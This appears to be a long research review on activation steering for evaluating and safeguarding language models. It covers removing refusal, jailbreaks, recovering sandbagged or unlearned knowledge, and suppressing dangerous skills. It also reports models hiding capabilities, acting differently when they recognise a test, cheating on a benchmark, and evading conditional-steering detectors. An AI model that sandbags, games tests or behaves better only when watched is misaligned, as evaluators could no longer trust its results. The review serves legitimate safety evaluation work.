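Removing refusal usually has little effect on general knowledge. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports that the MMLU scores of six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters changed by at most 2.1 percentage points. Removal can do more damage when refusal is more closely tied to the rest of the model. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), models trained to give extended refusals still refused more than 90% of harmful requests after an attempt to remove refusal, and they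 lost more usefulness and coherence than ordinary models. A low score on a capability test after such an attempt may therefore reflect damage caused by the attempt.

Studies of jailbreaks provide more evidence on how accurate models remain once they comply, although jailbreaks change the prompt and not the activations. Researchers can't easily grade answers to truly harmful questions, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, mostly made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics. They then used jailbreaks to get answers and measured the share of accuracy lost:

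loss = (original accuracy − accuracy when complying) / original accuracy

The loss of accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92%, depending on the jailbreak. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the school mathematics problems. The most damaging jailbreak in one setting cut that accuracy by 91%, to about 8%, while other jailbreaks hardly reduced it. How often a jailbreak got past refusals poorly predicted how much it reduced accuracy, and the 405B version of Llama lost about as much accuracy as the smaller ones.

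More recent models keep more of their accuracy when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models with five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning effort, lost only 7.7%. Many of the jailbreaks made the question hard to read, and the more capable models handled this better. That may explain why Nikolić and colleagues, with older models and different jailbreaks, found no benefit from size.

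The loss was larger for reasoning than for recall, averaging 21.8% across the models on difficult science questions that require reasoning and 12.0% on questions that mostly test biology knowledge. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful lost 40%. If steering does similar damage, evaluators will underestimate models most on long, complicated tasks, which are also the tasks where a capable model could do the most harm.

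### When the model hides a capability

A model can also accept a task and deliberately do it badly, which researchers call sandbagging. They usually study it by training a model to withhold a skill they know it has. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) recovered 94% to 101% of the withheld performance by changing activations in eleven models that had the capability. These models had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

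An evaluator with a new model is in a harder position, because nobody knows the model's full capability. If steering raises its score from 30% to 50%, the evaluator can't tell whether those 20 points are all of the hidden capability or a third of it. Models may also withhold knowledge or abilities in ways that researchers have not reproduced. For example, the censored Qwen models were not built for an experiment, and steering worked less well on them than other methods did.

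The amount of fine-tuning needed to elicit a capability roughly indicates how deeply it is hidden. If training on a few examples of honest effort on unrelated questions restores the capability, the model already had it and it was only shallowly hidden. If the capability appears only after long training on the subject itself, the training may have taught it.

### When later training has suppressed the knowledge

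Developers can train a finished model to forget private or dangerous material, which researchers call unlearning. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, tested whether unlearning really removes the material. They taught two models invented facts about 200 fictitious authors, which the models could not have learned anywhere else, and then trained them to forget two of the authors. Qwen2.5 7B's score on English questions about those two fell from 93 to about 3 out of 100.

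Steering restored about 50% of the forgotten knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma 2 9B, while random vectors restored much less. The researchers made the vector without using the forgotten facts, so the recovered facts must still have been in the weights. The vector came from English questions but also restored some of the facts in Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, as if the unlearning had suppressed recall in general instead of erasing each fact.

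To estimate the most that an attacker could recover with such a vector, Xiang and colleagues chose the steering strength using the same questions on which they report results. Someone who had to choose the strength in advance would probably recover less. The half that Qwen did not recover may still be in its weights, since the vector could have missed it.

Their main unlearning method taught the models to reply that they didn't know, which is close to teaching them to refuse, so it would be unsurprising if steering undid it. But the researchers saw the same pattern with two other methods that don't train the model to give that reply, one of which directly lowers the probability of the right answer.

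### When the knowledge was never in the training data

Developers can also remove dangerous material before training, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without biology text that could be misused. Their stricter filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. They tested the models on biology questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge useful in making a weapon. When the filtered models had to rate each possible answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance. Their performance in other subjects did not suffer.

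The researchers then trained the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what models with earlier safeguards could resist.

They also tried altering the models' activations, which tests the necessity claim directly. This raised scores on multiple-choice questions but not when the models rated each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the altered models had become better at guessing from the options. For example, always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original version of this test, where random guessing would score 25%. The researchers had removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but apparently this was not enough to prevent such guessing.

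The filtered models still did well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. They could read and reason about biology, and a prompt or a search tool could supply the facts they lacked. To learn what a filtered model could do in practice, an evaluator should therefore test it with the documents and tools that a user would have.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report a much lower figure for the amount of training needed to undo filtering. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and filtered out the most medical 20% of the training text. They counted how many tokens of medical papers they had to train a filtered model on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. In some models they combined filtering with unlearning after training. In others they added suppression, which repeatedly makes the model worse at predicting medical text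 while it is still learning everything else.

| Model size | Filtering alone | With unlearning afterwards | With suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 0.13M tokens | 0.17M | 0.39M |
| 224M | 0.12M | 0.17M | 0.47M |
| 521M | 0.12M | 0.16M | 1.58M |
| 1,030M | 0.10M | 0.15M | 2.09M |

For the largest model, 100,000 tokens were enough to undo filtering by this measure. That is about the length of a novel, too little to contain all the medical knowledge in the roughly four billion tokens of the kind the filter removed that the unfiltered model was trained on. The filtered model more likely learned the vocabulary and style of medical papers, which makes the next word easier to predict without much knowledge of the subject. O'Brien and colleagues tested factual knowledge instead, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

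Comparing the columns is more informative. Suppression raised the required training about 20-fold in the largest model, while unlearning afterwards raised it by only half. Even the higher figure is about 0.01% of the text originally used to train the model, so a determined attacker could do that much training at this scale. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that restoring filtered material would be fairly efficient for a developer but still expensive for an attacker. In either case, a finding that knowledge is absent applies only to the current weights.

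### What a steered success or failure proves

If a steered model passes a test for a dangerous capability, that shows the model has the capability, because a single vector added on every question can hardly supply the answers. This doesn't hold if the vector was trained on the test questions or if a model can pass the test by guessing well. Failing the test doesn't establish an upper limit on what the model can do, because the vector may have failed to elicit the competence or may have damaged it.

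Suppose an evaluator gives three models the same 200 questions on a dangerous subject, each with four options, so that guessing would score about 25%. The fine-tuning uses only questions on other subjects, so it can't teach the answers. These scores are invented:

| Run | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| Best prompt found | 33% | 41% | 27% |
| Steered | 64% | 35% | 28% |
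| Lightly fine-tuned | 58% | 71% | 29% |

All three models appear equally unable to answer the questions by default. Model A can answer at least 64% of them, and steering elicited slightly more correct answers from it than fine-tuning did. Model B can answer at least 71%, about twice the share it answered correctly when steered. The steered answers might help the evaluator explain this gap. If only half of them included a choice and 70% of those choices were correct, the total would be 35%, and the vector would probably have damaged the answers without removing the knowledge.

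For model C, every method gives a score close to guessing. A model that guesses on 200 questions will usually score between 19% and 31%, so none of the runs shows any knowledge. This is reasonable evidence, though not proof, that model C lacks the capability, and much better evidence than steering alone could give.

The evaluator should use each model's highest reliable score, not the average. If the developer had agreed to add safeguards to any model that scored above 60%, models A and B would both need them, even though only one of them exceeded 60% under steering.

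"Reliable" matters because evaluators often try many vectors. If they tried 100 on a model that was only guessing, and the results were independent, the best vector would score about 33% by chance. To avoid mistaking luck for capability, they can choose the vector on one set of questions and report its score on another. They should also test a random vector, but if it raises the score just as much, the capability may still be real.

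### Steering a model to treat a test as real use

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or hide what it can do. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which describes work at the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that test results could then fail to predict behaviour after release. The problem may get worse as models grow. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* reports that models' internal signal that they are being tested became stronger with size across 15 models, from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters.

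Models often don't mention that they have recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, 2026) could tell tests from real conversations using the activations of all six open models they studied, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness. The tests also differed from the conversations in subject and style, so the activations may partly reflect those differences. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* points out that evaluators who only read a model's output will miss awareness that the model acts on but never states. Evaluators can use steering to change the internal signal directly.

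Steering can change how often a model shows awareness of being tested. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured this rate in QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, when it received harmful requests. Steering against awareness lowered the rate from 22.9% to 0%, and steering towards it raised the rate to 54.7%. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that, in this line of work, the effect of steering on safety-relevant behaviour varied in size and direction from model to model.

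Steering against test awareness has made Anthropic's models behave worse. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) cites a result in which Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses in standard tests, but misbehaved in 8% of cases when steered with a vector that suppresses test awareness. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes a similar rise in misbehaviour in Claude Mythos, especially in cooperation with misuse. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 can largely tell tests from real use internally, but that this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

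If a model behaves less safely when steered to treat a test as real, there are two possible explanations. The model may have behaved well only because it recognised the test, in which case steering reveals what it would do in real use. Or the vector may have weakened its caution directly. Using a random vector as a control can't distinguish these, because it controls only for disturbing the activations. Evaluators could instead add the original vector in conversations that the model already treats as real. If unsafe behaviour rises there too, the vector does more than change whether the model thinks it is being tested.

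Test awareness also has more than one form. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B sometimes reasoned that the user was testing its ability and sometimes that the user was testing its boundaries. It complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that the test was of its ability. A vector that suppresses both kinds of reasoning could therefore raise or lower compliance, depending on which was more common.

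Experiments with prompts also suggest that the supposed purpose of a test matters. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that telling six models at OpenAI that they were being tested had no significant effect on their success in safety tests. Giving them a purpose for the test changed their success substantially, and the right purpose had the opposite effect to a wrong one. All six models also did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations, so awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look safer than it is.

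Other models may respond to a simpler hint. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of attempts instead of 34%, while Fable 5.1 only dropped from 57% to 53%. The experiment was small, and the author calls it very tentative. The line did give some idea of what the benchmark measured, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's.

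Developers don't always report how test awareness affects a model's behaviour. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that test awareness shaped a choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but that Anthropic gave little indication of whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

In a capability test, steering a model to treat the questions as real use should raise its score only if the model was holding back. A clear rise would therefore be a sign of sandbagging, provided that random vectors don't produce a similar one. If the score stays the same, the model may still be sandbagging in a way that the vector did not affect. A lower score could just mean that the steering damaged the model's output. When Heidari and colleagues steered Qwen3-32B too strongly along the test-awareness direction, some of its answers were empty.

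### Could an ordinary prompt lead to the same result?

Most users can only type prompts, so a model's success under steering does not show that they could get the same answer. Mishra and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, no prompt puts a model in exactly the state that steering produces. A prompt is a limited number of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so there are finitely many possible prompts, and each produces one set of activations. Activations can take a continuous range of values, so a steering vector that starts from one of these sets has zero probability of landing exactly on another. Even if someone designed a vector to do so, the two states would differ again at the next token with probability 1.

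Mishra and colleagues overstate their result when they say that no real prompt leads to the steered behaviour. Their proof shows that a prompt almost surely can't produce exactly the same internal state as steering. It builds on an earlier finding that two different prompts almost surely never produce the same state either, yet "What is the capital of France?" and "Name the capital of France" both lead to "Paris". Their experiments on three models found no prompts that closely matched the steered activations, but very different activations can lead to the same answer.

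Prompts can clearly affect refusal in a similar way to steering, since jailbreaks also make models comply. The Yes-or-No experiments with personas in Llama 3.1 8B also suggest that prompting and steering can have similar effects, because worked examples and steering both moved the answer along the same scale. Evaluators have to test case by case whether a prompt can match a particular steered result.

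If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with the necessary skill can steer it, so evaluators should assume that users can get the model to do any dangerous task it completes under steering. If the developer keeps the weights private, success under steering still shows that the model has a competence that a future jailbreak or leak of the weights could expose, but it doesn't show how likely either is.

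## Using steering to suppress dangerous behaviour

A developer who keeps a model's weights private can leave a steering vector on for every user to push the model away from a dangerous behaviour. This requires much less competence from the model than eliciting a skill does. A model needs to know biology to answer a biology question well, but it can fail to answer in many ways that require no knowledge.

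Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, measured this asymmetry in Gemma 2 2B using questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They broke the model's activations into features, then suppressed those linked to the original answer and amplified those linked to another answer, such as Sacramento. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of random features.

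| Questions about | Original answer gone, chosen features | New answer given, chosen features | Original answer gone, random features | New answer given, random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 92.8% | 31.4% | 83.4% | 4.6% |
| Authors | 64.4% | 6.7% | 88.1% | 0.0% |
| Company founders | 64.4% | 23.5% | 87.4% | 0.5% |
| Painters | 37.8% | 4.4% | 74.4% | 0.0% |

Random features usually removed the original answer but almost never produced the new one. When Birardi and Paulo tuned the strength and the choice of features for each pair of answers, the chosen features produced the new state capital in 72.8% of cases, while random features produced the new answer in less than 8% of cases on every set of questions.

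A fall in a dangerous skill is therefore weak evidence that a vector has found that skill, because almost any large disturbance would cause one. Suppressing one behaviour while sparing the rest is harder. The model has to represent the behaviour in a form that the vector can act on, separately from the abilities worth keeping. One way to do this is to remove a direction v, scaled to length one, from the activations:

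h′ = h − ⟨h, v⟩ · v

If a behaviour depends on several directions, removing one may leave the others working. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) therefore extends the formula to several directions at once. It uses addition to test whether the directions are enough to produce a behaviour, and removal to test whether the behaviour requires them.

Suppressing a behaviour also doesn't determine what the model will do instead. Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, steered Gemma 3 4B by adding vectors to its weights, not its activations. One vector could reduce the share of answers in which the model asked for missing information from 50% to zero, but could raise it only to 55%. When the model stopped asking, it replied "Okay." to incomplete requests. Another vector had large effects in both directions and could move the use of bulleted lists from 33% down to zero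 or up to 94%.

### An early attempt to suppress coding ability

Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) made one of the first attempts to suppress a broad skill in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*. They tried to make Llama 2 7B Chat worse at code without making it worse at ordinary text. They averaged the model's activations over 5,000 samples of code and 5,000 of text, then subtracted the code average and added the text average as the model ran. They measured ability by how often the model's top prediction for the next token was correct.

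At layer 15, the strongest settings they highlight cut correct predictions by 40% on code and 20% on text. A gentler setting cut them by 10% and 3%. A vector against Python alone gave a similar trade-off, although they had expected a narrower target to be easier. At the first layer, the vector against coding made the model better at code, which they could not explain. An earlier method that permanently removed parts of the network was substantially more selective.

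Van der Weij and colleagues write that it is unclear whether even a 20% fall in next-token accuracy on code would reduce the risk from a model whose coding is dangerous. One reason for doubt is that attackers can try repeatedly. If suppression cut a model's chance of writing a working attack program from 60% to 20% per attempt, ten independent attempts would still produce at least one working program 89% of the time.

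"Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours" tested whether one vector could control five behaviours, including short-sightedness and wealth-seeking. Merging five separate vectors into one mostly failed. Adding each vector at a different layer worked better, though only two of the five behaviours changed substantially and reliably. A safeguard meant to suppress many dangerous behaviours at once would also have to combine vectors without losing their effects.

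### Steering within a budget for lost capability

Later work treats the trade-off as a budget. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj sets a limit on how much capability a vector may cost, then looks for the strongest steering within it. The study covers seven behaviours, including flattery, refusal and hallucination (making things up), in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Steering each behaviour both up and down gives 56 cases. For each case, Raj

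1. made a contrastive vector at every layer and chose the layer where steering most changed the model's answers to two-option questions
2. tried several strengths at that layer and measured accuracy on MMLU, a science test and a common-sense test
3. chose the strength with the largest change in behaviour that met the budget
4. fixed those settings and tested them on new questions.

A strength α met the budget if, on every one of the three tests,

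L(α) ≥ −budget

where L(α) is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy. If no useful strength qualified, the model stayed unsteered.

| Budget | Cases with a usable strength | Passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

To pass on the new questions, a vector had to change the behaviour and keep the loss of capability within the budget. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 vectors still changed the behaviour, so nearly all the failures came from lost capability. Some of those losses may not be real, because each test had at most about 1,500 questions. Raj acknowledges that with so few questions, the confidence interval alone could use up much of a 1-point budget.

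On new questions, steering moved the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, while random vectors had almost no effect. The average was 16.8 points in Llama 2 7B, 16.3 in Mistral 7B, 8.8 in Llama 3.1 8B and 8.1 in Qwen2.5 7B. Steering affected Qwen least, but Qwen also kept its abilities best, passing in 12 of 14 cases at the 3-point budget, compared with 8 of 14 for Mistral.

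The effects were less consistent when the models wrote their own answers. A judge model scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4, using the settings for the 3-point budget:

| Behaviour | Steered against | No steering | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Flattery was easier to suppress than to increase, but steering against hallucination seems to have made it slightly worse. A model can stop flattering just by withholding praise, but to stop making things up it has to know the answer or recognise that it doesn't. Suppressing hallucination may depend on competence much as elicitation does. The vectors did better on two-option questions from TruthfulQA, where the model only has to recognise the true answer. Steering against hallucination improved results on these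 questions by 4 to 9 points in three of the models, but not in Qwen.

The budget protected only the three abilities that Raj measured. At the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K fell by an average of 10.2 points, though the test used only 64 questions and the fall was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases. Steering Llama 3.1 8B against refusal also left it unable to finish its answers to 7 of 24 prompts.

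A steering vector can weaken an unrelated safeguard. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) finds that steering towards flattery or openness generally made jailbreaks more successful, while steering towards cooperation with other AI systems made them less successful. A developer who adds a vector to make a model's tone friendlier would therefore need to repeat the safety tests.

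### Steering only when there is a reason to

A steering vector applied to every prompt affects every answer, including the great majority that pose no danger. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) uses a second vector to detect harmful requests and adds the refusal vector only when it detects one. In all seven models tested, this raised refusals of harmful requests and left refusals of harmless ones largely unchanged. Adding the refusal vector to every prompt raised refusals of both kinds.

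*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to dangerous knowledge. A small separate model compares each request with the material the developer wants to suppress. If the two are similar enough, the method turns the activations away from that material without changing their length. Otherwise the main model runs unchanged.

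They tested it on WMDP, a benchmark of four-option questions used as a proxy for knowledge that helps people build weapons or attack computers. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its MMLU accuracy fell by less than one point. This is a far better trade-off than van der Weij and colleagues found, though the measures differ. MMLU also covers so many subjects that its average could hide a large loss of harmless computer security knowledge. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) also reports that conditional suppression of hazardous features preserves more safe knowledge than earlier methods.

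The detector matters as much as the vector. Turani and colleagues also tried to suppress facts about fictitious authors that they had taught to several models. Applying a single vector to every request reduced the smallest Llama model's score for general usefulness to zero, but the score hardly changed when they used the detector. However, the detector caught only 86% of questions about the fictitious authors, and 74% when the questions came inside known jailbreaks. The rest reached an unsteered model. An attacker who studied the detector could probably get more questions past it.

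When the detector did fire, steering suppressed the facts more than an instruction to refuse did. Turani and colleagues compared the two by keeping the detector but replacing the vector with the instruction. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how far the model had forgotten the facts, steering scored 0.68 and the instruction scored 0.13. The instruction stopped the model from stating the answer but left it almost as probable internally as before, so another prompt might still elicit it.

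A detector that reads only the request will miss dangers that develop during a conversation. Lu and colleagues found that models stayed close to their default assistant character in long conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI, even without a jailbreak. This drift made harmful answers more likely. Their activation capping responds to the drift, not to the request. But the jailbreaks in that study succeeded 65% to 89% of the time without capping, so cutting harmful answers by nearly 60% would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of the answers harmful.

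Herbster and colleagues made a similar decision at every token. One of their methods also varies the size of the correction, so a token just on the dishonest side of the boundary gets only a small one. This method preserved general ability better than their other methods. In multi-turn conversations, always-on steering made the model repeat itself much more than conditional steering did.

### Do vectors made from chat work in agents?

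Developers increasingly deploy models as agents, which plan, use tools and act over many steps, but researchers have made and tuned most steering vectors in ordinary chat. Pinto (2026), in *Present but Rescaled*, gave models the same requests in chat and in an agent format that alternates written reasoning with tool calls. The comparison is a ratio:

T = effect of steering in the agent / effect of steering in chat

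A ratio of 1 means that the vector works equally well in both.

| Purpose of the vector | Model | T |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model refuse | Qwen2.5 7B | at least 3.68 |
| Make the model refuse | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06 |
| Stop the model refusing | Gemma 2 9B | 2.00 |
| Stop the model refusing | Qwen2.5 7B | 1.41 |
| Stop the model refusing | Yi 1.5 9B | 0.43 |

The Llama result is the most worrying for using steering as a safeguard. At that ratio, a vector that raised refusals by 50 percentage points in chat would raise them by only about 3 in an agent. In Gemma and Qwen, however, a vector that an attacker used to suppress refusals would do more damage in an agent than chat tests suggest.

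In the three models that Pinto checked, the vector reached the later layers at 83% to 116% of its strength in chat, so those layers must have responded to it differently. The change appeared as soon as the prompt used the agent format, before any tool had returned a result. Missing competence probably doesn't explain the change, because these models can all refuse a request.

A different steering strength might solve much of the problem. Pinto tested a range of strengths and found that producing the same effect took more steering in an agent than in chat for Llama, but less for the other models with clear results. A developer would therefore have to tune the strength for each model in the setting where it will run. Removing the refusal direction from Qwen's weights worked about equally well in chat and in the agent (T = 0.93), so the problem may be specific to adding a vector.

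Agents also face attacks that chatbots don't, such as malicious instructions hidden in the description of a tool. Refusing is a poor defence, because the user still wants the task done. *Activation Steering for Tool-Poisoning Defense in Language-Model Agents* finds that a fixed vector can substantially change how well Qwen3-8B resists these attacks. The vector often worked by making the hidden instructions less salient to the model rather than by making it refuse more often.

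### Steering compared with leaving the knowledge out

As a safeguard, steering takes little compute and is flexible. Turani and colleagues prepared their vectors in 1 to 11 minutes on a single GPU. When they suppressed ten groups of authors one after another, their results stayed stable, while half of the pairings of a model with a training-based method collapsed. A developer can inspect, adjust or remove a vector at any time, and could, for example, switch it off for a vetted biosecurity laboratory while keeping it on for everyone else.

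A model steered away from a dangerous behaviour still has the competence for it. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) warns that carefully written jailbreaks can bring back knowledge that steering suppresses, and *CRISP* (2025) changes the weights instead because steering leaves them unchanged. If a developer publishes the weights, users can run the model without the steering vector. Even if the weights are private, the model may occasionally recover from steering by itself. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the self-correction they saw in Llama 3.3 70B could protect a model from hostile steering but could also undermine steering meant to keep it safe.

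Changing a model's weights after training isn't necessarily more secure than steering. Xiang and colleagues trained models to forget certain facts, but a steering vector restored half or more of those facts. Keeping the knowledge out of the training data protects better. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood long additional training on the missing material, whereas removing the vector is enough to undo steering.

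Turani and colleagues tested how closely steering can imitate a model that never learned the material. When they suppressed knowledge of 1% of the fictitious authors, a statistical test could not distinguish the answers of two steered Llama models from those of models never trained on those authors, but it could when they suppressed 5%. Even perfect steering would match only the answers, because the steered model would still hold the facts in its weights.

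Filtering requires developers to decide before training what to remove, and they can't restore it for a legitimate user without further training or supplying documents. Filtering also does little against flattery or deception, which need no specialist knowledge and which a model could learn from almost any large collection of human writing. Steering is better suited to these behaviours and to dangers that developers discover only after training. Coding is harder to deal with by either method because the skills that help an attacker break into a system also help its owner repair it. Filtering them out would remove much of what makes the model useful, and a steering vector would have to distinguish attack from repair.
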